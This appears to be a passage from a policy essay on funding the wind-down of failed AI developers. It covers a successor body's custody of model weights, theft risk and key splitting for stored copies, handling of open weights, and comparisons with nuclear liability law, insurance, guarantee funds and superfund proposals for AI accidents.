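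The successor's legal authority has to be in place before the developer fails, since a liquidator has no reason to grant it for free. The successor would need the right to enter the premises, hold the weights, run them for tests and delete them. Some of the developer's software licences may end when it goes bankrupt, so the law should let the successor use that software for safety work. As with STUK and abandoned waste, the successor might not need a licence for the model but should have to meet the same security standards as any developer.

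Colorado's rule on liability is the better one to copy. If a handover released a developer from all claims, the developer could hide a fault, pay the expected cost of monitoring and leave the public with the consequences. Keeping the developer liable for its past conduct would discourage this, unless its owners planned to dissolve it soon afterwards.

### Who could take over

| Candidate | Competence | Security | Main conflict of interest |
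|---|---|---|---|
| Public AI safety institute | Strong in testing, weaker in running models for customers | Can use government facilities | The government may want the weights for itself |
| Industry body | Strong if members lend good staff | Potentially strong | Members may play down faults or study a rival's model |
| Another developer | Strong | Strong at the largest companies | It competes with the failed developer |
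| Archive | Strong with documents, weak with live models | Usually too weak for dangerous weights | Few |

Posiva is a good example of an industry body. Fortum and TVO share its costs and expertise, and neither gains an advantage by burying the other's fuel. AI developers would find it much harder to share such a body, because a company could learn a great deal from a rival's weights. Its owners might also fail together in a slump, when it had the most work to do. Posiva's owners could fail too, but then the Finnish state would have to take over.

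A competing developer could probably take over most quickly because it already has suitable chips, guards and engineers. But it might use the failed company's models to improve its own, or push their remaining customers towards its products. A regulator could hire it for a narrow, supervised task, such as keeping a hospital's diagnostic model running for three months, but should not give it permanent custody of the weights.

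An archive such as a national library could look after technical files for decades, and it has no products to sell. It could also keep the weights of old models that are weaker than those anyone can download. But it should not have to protect a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

A public institute is best suited to take overall responsibility, because it can be given legal powers and need not make a profit. Its weakness is that it belongs to the government, whose intelligence or military officials might want to use a capable model that the institute had just taken over. The law could forbid this, keep the institute separate from intelligence and military agencies, and require a record of every access to the weights, but outsiders would still find it hard to check whether the government complied. An institute that had tested a model before release might also be slow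 to admit that it had missed a fault, so a different team should review later incidents.

The most workable choice would be a small public body that holds the duty and the legal powers but hires others for much of the work. It could pay an archive to keep the records and a secure data centre to store the weights. It would need a few permanent staff even in years when no developer failed, because recruiting a team after a failure would delay the work. Ten people at €200,000 each would cost €2 million a year, or €200,000 per developer if split among ten. This cost should be separate from the developers' individual reserves, because all the developers benefit from having the staff in place.

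### Why stored copies are a theft risk

A successor could ask every developer to deposit a copy of its weights in advance, so that a bankrupt developer or an unpaid data centre could not destroy the only copy. But any extra copy adds some risk of theft. As a hypothetical example, if each site had a 1 percent chance of a theft each year and the risks were independent, the chance of a theft over ten years would be almost 10 percent with one site and about 18 percent with two. A central vault would be especially attractive to thieves, since one corrupt employee might be able to take several companies' models.

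Encryption reduces the risk if the key is stored separately. To avoid relying on one keeper, the developer can use secret sharing, which divides the key so that only a group of holders can rebuild it. In the simplest version, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder receives a different point on the line. Any two holders can draw the line and find the key, but one holder can't, because lines of every slope pass through a single point. To require three holders, the developer can use a curve that takes three points to determine.

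If any three of five holders can rebuild the key, the system can survive the loss of two parts and the theft of two others. If each holder has a 10 percent chance of losing its part over ten years, the chance that at least three do so is about 0.9 percent. The same calculation gives the chance that a thief obtains three parts, if each has a 10 percent chance of being stolen. The holders could be the developer, the regulator, a court, a bank and a university, so that a single failure or bribe would not be enough to lose or expose the key. These figures assume that the holders' risks are independent, so they would not apply if all five kept their parts with the same cloud company.

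Encryption gives the weights only limited protection. A thief who copies the encrypted file can keep it until somebody finds a weakness in the encryption method, and the successor cannot re-encrypt the stolen copy. The successor must also decrypt the weights whenever it runs the model, which is when they are most exposed.

For most models, an early deposit is probably not worth the risk. The developer can guard its own copies while it is solvent and give the successor the register and a right of entry. If nobody has a good reason to keep the model after the developer fails, the successor can delete it on arrival. Early deposit makes more sense for a model that a hospital or power grid depends on, or that investigators still need. A handover law need not settle the separate dispute over whether to keep the weights of other old models.

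### What a successor can do about open weights

The successor does not need to protect weights from theft if the developer has already published them. It cannot recall those weights, but it can continue monitoring for misuse as the developer did.

The successor should quickly take over the accounts and web addresses through which the developer distributed the model. If a web address expires, anyone can buy it and offer a harmful program under the developer's name. Anyone with the password to the developer's account on a download site could do the same. The successor should also take over the keys the developer used to sign its files, because users rely on those signatures to tell a genuine version from a forgery.

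The successor can then keep a list of digital fingerprints, which are short codes computed from the original files. Even a tiny change to a file produces a different code, so users can check whether their copy matches the original, although a match does not mean the model is safe. The successor can also keep publishing warnings about new faults and, if the fund has paid for engineers, corrected versions.

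The successor also needs a public end date for this work. Six months before the money for an open model runs out, the successor could warn registered users, publish any remaining safety records that would not help an attacker, and name another contact for fault reports if one exists. A company still using the model would then have time to replace it or pay for its own monitoring.

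## Accidents and other harm the reserve cannot be sized for

The body that takes over a failed developer's models may have money for guards and analysts, but that money does not compensate people whom a model has already harmed. Nuclear law keeps compensation for accidents separate from funding for waste. Finland's Nuclear Energy Act governs waste and saving for its cost, as the government's bill for the new act describes (Finnish Parliament, *HE 24/2026 vp*, 2026). A different law governs compensation for accidents.

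A nuclear company knows it will have to deal with its waste, so it can estimate the cost and save for it. An accident is unlikely, but it may cost more than the company is worth. Suppose a plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would cause €50 billion of damage. The expected cost is €5 million a year, which the owner could easily put aside. After thirty years the reserve would hold €150 million before investment returns. That would cover only 0.3 percent of the damage from an accident, and none of it would be needed if no accident happened. Pooling the risk among many plants works better than saving for it at each one, though even a pool may need government backing.

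### How nuclear law pays for accidents

Finland's *Nuclear Liability Act* (1972) requires a plant's operator to compensate the victims of an accident even if nobody at the plant was at fault. The main exception is an accident that results directly from war or insurrection. Victims can normally claim only from the operator or its insurer. This rule, known as channelling, means they don't have to find out whether the operator, a builder or a supplier made the mistake.

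The operator's liability is unlimited for damage in Finland. For damage abroad, the limit for a power plant is €1.2 billion. The act also covers reactors during dismantling and stores of nuclear waste, so a company that has paid everything it owes to the waste fund still needs accident cover.

A Finnish nuclear operator must carry insurance of up to €1.2 billion under an amendment to the country's nuclear liability law, *Laki ydinvastuulain muuttamisesta annetun lain muuttamisesta* (Finlex, 2021). If victims cannot get their money from the insurer, the state pays, up to a combined total of €1.2 billion. Some public money is available above that under an international agreement. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the European minimums as €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from national cover and €300 million from the participating states together. Finland requires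 operators to insure the first two amounts. If an accident did €3 billion of damage in Finland, insurance and the international money would cover about half, and the operator would owe the rest from its own assets.

Even in the long-established nuclear industry, insurers are reluctant to cover injuries that appear late. Finlex's *Laki ydinvastuulain muuttamisesta* (2021) therefore allows Finland's government to guarantee insurance for injuries that emerge between 10 and 30 years after an accident, up to a total of €6 billion. The government may do so only if insurers cannot get enough reinsurance on reasonable terms. Each guarantee lasts at most a year, and the state can recover from the operator whatever it pays out.

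In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 originally backed operators' private insurance with a federal guarantee, which has since been largely replaced by a pool that the operators fund. Each operator buys private insurance for its reactor. If an accident costs more than the insurance covers, all reactor operators share the excess up to a limit, whoever caused the accident. PolicyRisk's *Price-Anderson Act* (2026) puts the private insurance at about $450 million per reactor and the total at roughly $13.5 billion, although these amounts rise periodically and may now be higher. The scheme runs until the end of 2065. Most of the money is collected only after an accident.

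### Why victims' claims would empty the reserve

Suppose the invented developer has €320 million in its reserve when criminals use one of its old models to shut down a hospital network, and injured patients win €1 billion in damages. If the reserve had to pay them, it would cover 32 percent of the damages and have no money left to guard the weights. Claims that large can also arise without an accident. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

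A fund manager would find it very hard to turn away injured patients to keep paying security guards. The law should therefore specify in advance that the reserve pays only for planned work. Finland's liability act is a useful guide to borderline cases because it treats reasonable emergency measures after an accident as part of the damage. By the same rule, the reserve would pay for the analysts who discover that somebody has stolen a model, while the accident system would pay for an urgent effort to trace the copies and protect likely targets.

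Critics can fairly object that such a reserve covers the small costs but not the largest one. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the filing for its planned share sale. A few hundred million euros for guards and analysts looks trivial by comparison. A government that created the fund might also tell voters that AI developers were now paying for the risks they create, when most of the risk was still uncovered.

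The critics are right about the scale of the harm. If legislators had time for only one law, compulsory cover for accidents would probably matter more than a decommissioning reserve. But their objection is a reason to build a second system for accidents. Spending the decommissioning reserve on victims would not come close to compensating them, and it would stop work that prevents some of the harm, such as guarding models against theft. Neither system would help with the very worst outcomes, and Trout (2024) points out in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that governments could not pay after an existential catastrophe either.

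### How much insurance AI developers have

OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks in October 2025, according to Semafor, which noted that the figure was disputed. Even $300 million would be less than the private insurance on one American reactor. OpenAI was also considering self-insurance, which means setting aside some of its investors' money for claims, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*.

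Anthropic's insurance did not cover all of its copyright settlement, so the company paid part of it from its own funds. Sellers adds that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without limit. Such promises protect those parties only as far as the company can pay. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). A net loss can include accounting entries that use no cash, but it is doubtful that a company with losses on that scale can insure itself. The filing also warns that the entire insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident.

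Insurers have little history to use in pricing AI accidents, and The Decoder reports that they fear enormous court awards against young technology companies. They also worry that one fault could produce thousands of claims at once. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a 1 percent chance a year of a €1 million claim. If the risks are independent, the insurer will pay about €10 million in a typical year and very rarely more than €20 million. If all the hospitals use the same model and a single fault would affect them all, the insurer may pay nothing for decades and then €1 billion in one year. The average cost is the same, but the insurer needs to have about fifty times as much money available.

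Many insurers are therefore withdrawing cover for AI-related damage. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked American state regulators for permission to exclude it from general liability policies, and regulators approved more than 80 percent of the requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reports that the industry is preparing for more exclusions. Ordinary businesses hold most general liability policies, so a patient who sued a clinic over an AI system's advice might find that neither the clinic nor the developer had enough cover.

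*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an essay on the OECD's AI site, argues that insurers should reward careful customers instead of excluding AI altogether. It cites the 2008 financial crisis, when insurers guaranteed complex mortgage products they could not properly assess, and some needed rescuing. That history also supports the insurers who are holding back, because a company that has misjudged the risk may be unable to pay claims after the disaster it was meant to cover. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants the US government to help build the AI insurance market, partly through a staged federal backstop similar to Price-Anderson.

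### A guarantee fund for harm nobody foresaw

Liability insurance pays only if somebody is liable. Courts usually hold people responsible only for harm they could have foreseen, and some AI failures are very hard to foresee. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a program on ten pictures of wolves and ten of huskies. Every wolf picture had snow in the background, so the program mistook huskies in snow for wolves. The researchers chose the pictures to cause this mistake, but a medical program could pick up a similar shortcut without anyone noticing.

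Erdélyi and Erdélyi propose guarantee funds for victims who have little chance of winning in court. They borrow the idea from the schemes that repay savers when a bank fails. Each industry would have its own fund, and AI companies would have to contribute. Victims would apply to the fund and give up the right to sue if they accepted an award. Compensation could arrive much faster than through a lawsuit, and nobody would have to prove that a developer should have expected the failure.

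The funds would collect their money in advance. Collecting it after a disaster, as the American nuclear pool does, would make contributors pay when they were already in difficulty. This would be a serious problem for a pool of perhaps ten AI developers, because the accident they were paying for might also frighten away their customers.

A shared fund can make its members careless, since the others help pay for each member's mistakes. Erdélyi and Erdélyi therefore want riskier companies to contribute more, but they leave open how the fund would measure risk and how much harm it would cover. They also considered a crisis large enough to exhaust such funds "a highly remote possibility", which looks optimistic given Anthropic's warnings to its investors.

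### A compulsory government indemnity

Trout would have the government insure against disasters too large for private insurers. After a disaster, no government can convincingly refuse to help the victims or to rescue an important industry, so taxpayers already carry much of the risk. Trout concludes that the state should charge developers for it. Anyone training a model above a certain computing threshold would pay a fee for each training run.

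The fee is meant to reflect the risk. American nuclear operators once paid for a government indemnity according to their plants' maximum power output. Trout observes that this gave operators a reason to build smaller plants but not to run them more carefully.

Officials would price the risk of AI by regularly surveying experts, including the developers, about how likely particular disasters are. A technique called the Bayesian Truth Serum would reward answers that were more common than the respondents predicted. If the group expected 15 percent of the experts to put a risk above 1 in 1,000, and 30 percent did, that 30 percent would earn a bonus. In theory, each expert does best by answering honestly if they expect most of the others to be honest too. Developers gain from low estimates, so independent experts would make up most of the panel, and officials could ignore a developer's own answer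 when setting its fee.

Honest experts can still disagree widely about how likely a disaster is. If a disaster would cost €100 billion, an estimated chance of 1 in 1,000 implies a fee of €100 million, while 1 in 100,000 implies €1 million. A survey can combine the two estimates, but there is no record of past disasters to check the result against.

Trout also recommends tying the fee to the computing used in training, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. Unless officials also adjusted it for each developer's precautions, the fee would have the same fault as the nuclear fee. Because a developer would pay the fee when it trained a model, it would save nothing by monitoring the model carefully after release.

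The fees would not build up a reserve for victims, because Trout wants to spend them on public projects such as safety research. The state would add to developers' own research contributions by a formula that favours widely supported projects:

total funding = (sum of the square roots of the contributions)²

If four developers each gave €1 million, the project would receive €16 million, including €12 million from the state. If one developer alone gave €4 million, the state would add nothing. After a disaster, compensation would have to come from the treasury, because the developers' fees would already be gone. A government with sound finances could probably pay for a very large accident, but taxpayers would bear the cost.

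### Sending the bill afterwards

Frazier's *Building an AI Superfund* (2024) proposes waiting until harm occurs, then dividing the public costs among the companies that contributed most to it. The proposal is modeled on Vermont's Climate Superfund Act, which applies to companies responsible for more than about a billion tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions over roughly twenty years. These companies must pay a share of what climate change costs the state, whether or not they broke any law at the time.

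In Frazier's example, cyberattacks increase over five years, and investigators trace a meaningful fraction of them to advances in AI. The developers of the leading models would then pay part of the public cost of recovery. Companies that replaced workers with AI very quickly might also pay towards retraining. This approach doesn't require predicting accidents, and it covers diffuse damage for which no single victim could sue.

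Frazier concedes that fair apportionment is "a big if". Scientists can estimate how many tonnes of carbon dioxide a company's products have released, and a tonne warms the planet equally whoever emitted it. AI's part in a wave of cyberattacks has no such common unit. Frazier suggests that the small number of leading developers would make the division easier, but a company's popularity does not show that criminals used its model. When Frazier wrote, Vermont itself was still working out whom to charge and how much, and expected lawsuits over penalising conduct that had been legal. Charging developers years later also collects nothing from those that have since closed.

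### Harm that crosses borders

Tran considers victims who live in a different country from the developer. A company in Southeast Asia might use an open American model to build a medical chatbot that gives patients false information. The patients could probably sue the local company, but it is unclear whether they could sue the American developer, and their country's courts or insurers may be weak.

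During the COVID-19 pandemic, international programmes compensated people for vaccine injuries without requiring proof of fault, even in conflict zones. Tran draws on these programmes, nuclear liability and the handling of financial crises to suggest that AI will need several layers: strict liability, shared compensation funds, channelling of claims to one party, and risk-sharing between countries. Tran deliberately proposes no specific institution, so the paper is more useful as a list of problems any scheme would have to solve.

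One of those problems is which company to channel the claims to. A nuclear plant has an obvious operator with large assets, whereas several companies may have trained, modified and sold an AI system. If the law channelled every claim to a start-up that adapted an open model, the start-up could not pay. If it channelled them to the original developer, that company would be liable for changes it never saw, and many developers would stop publishing weights. When countries negotiated the nuclear rules, Germany and Austria raised the related objection that channelling lets a negligent supplier escape liability.

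Tran also doubts that the public should pay. Vaccines protect even people who don't receive them, but AI companies mainly sell products for profit, so under a state guarantee taxpayers could cover the losses while shareholders keep the gains. The objection is weaker where a government uses the system, as the Dutch tax authority did. Rivalry between the United States and China makes a global fund unlikely in any case.

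### Which payments reward care

A scheme can compensate victims well and still give developers no reason to prevent the next accident. How much care a developer takes under the scheme depends on what it can do to lower its own bill.

| Form of payment | What lowers the bill | Safety work that may earn nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Flat levy on tokens | Selling fewer tokens | Almost all of it |
| Liability-based charge | Finishing planned work or leaving less of it | Preventing accidents |
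| Trout's risk-priced fee | Lower risk estimates from the experts | Precautions the experts cannot see |
| Frazier's superfund | A smaller share of the blame | Precautions that investigators cannot credit to one company |
| Private insurance | Meeting the insurer's conditions | Preventing losses that the policy excludes or that exceed its limit |

Suppose a superfund charges a developer for 25 percent of all AI-related damage because it has 25 percent of the market. If the developer spent €10 million on better safeguards, it would prevent €30 million of damage, and society would gain €20 million. But the developer's bill would fall by only €7.5 million, so it would lose €2.5 million. If investigators could trace the damage to particular models, the developer would save the full €30 million and would have a strong reason to pay for the safeguards.

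Private insurers can do better than this because they can inspect a customer before agreeing to cover it and make it pay the first part of any loss. They have less influence over damage above the policy's limit. If a developer has cover of €300 million and other assets of €2 billion, neither the developer nor its insurer will lose anything more when the damage rises from €3 billion to €30 billion. This is the same judgment-proof problem at a higher level of damage, and larger compulsory cover would only raise the level at which it begins.

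Under a liability-based charge, a developer pays less into the reserve if it leaves less work for others, for example by deleting spare copies, keeping good records or holding back the weights of a dangerous model. Some of these steps also make accidents less likely, but only as a side effect. A developer that released an unsafe model and promptly withdrew it could still have a small decommissioning bill.

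A regulator could start charging for accident risk based on behaviour it can observe. It could raise a developer's contribution to a separate accident pool when the developer failed a security test, reported an incident late or left a known fault uncorrected. This charge would miss dangers that no test had found, but it would give developers a reason to fix known faults and would not require experts to agree on the odds of a catastrophe.
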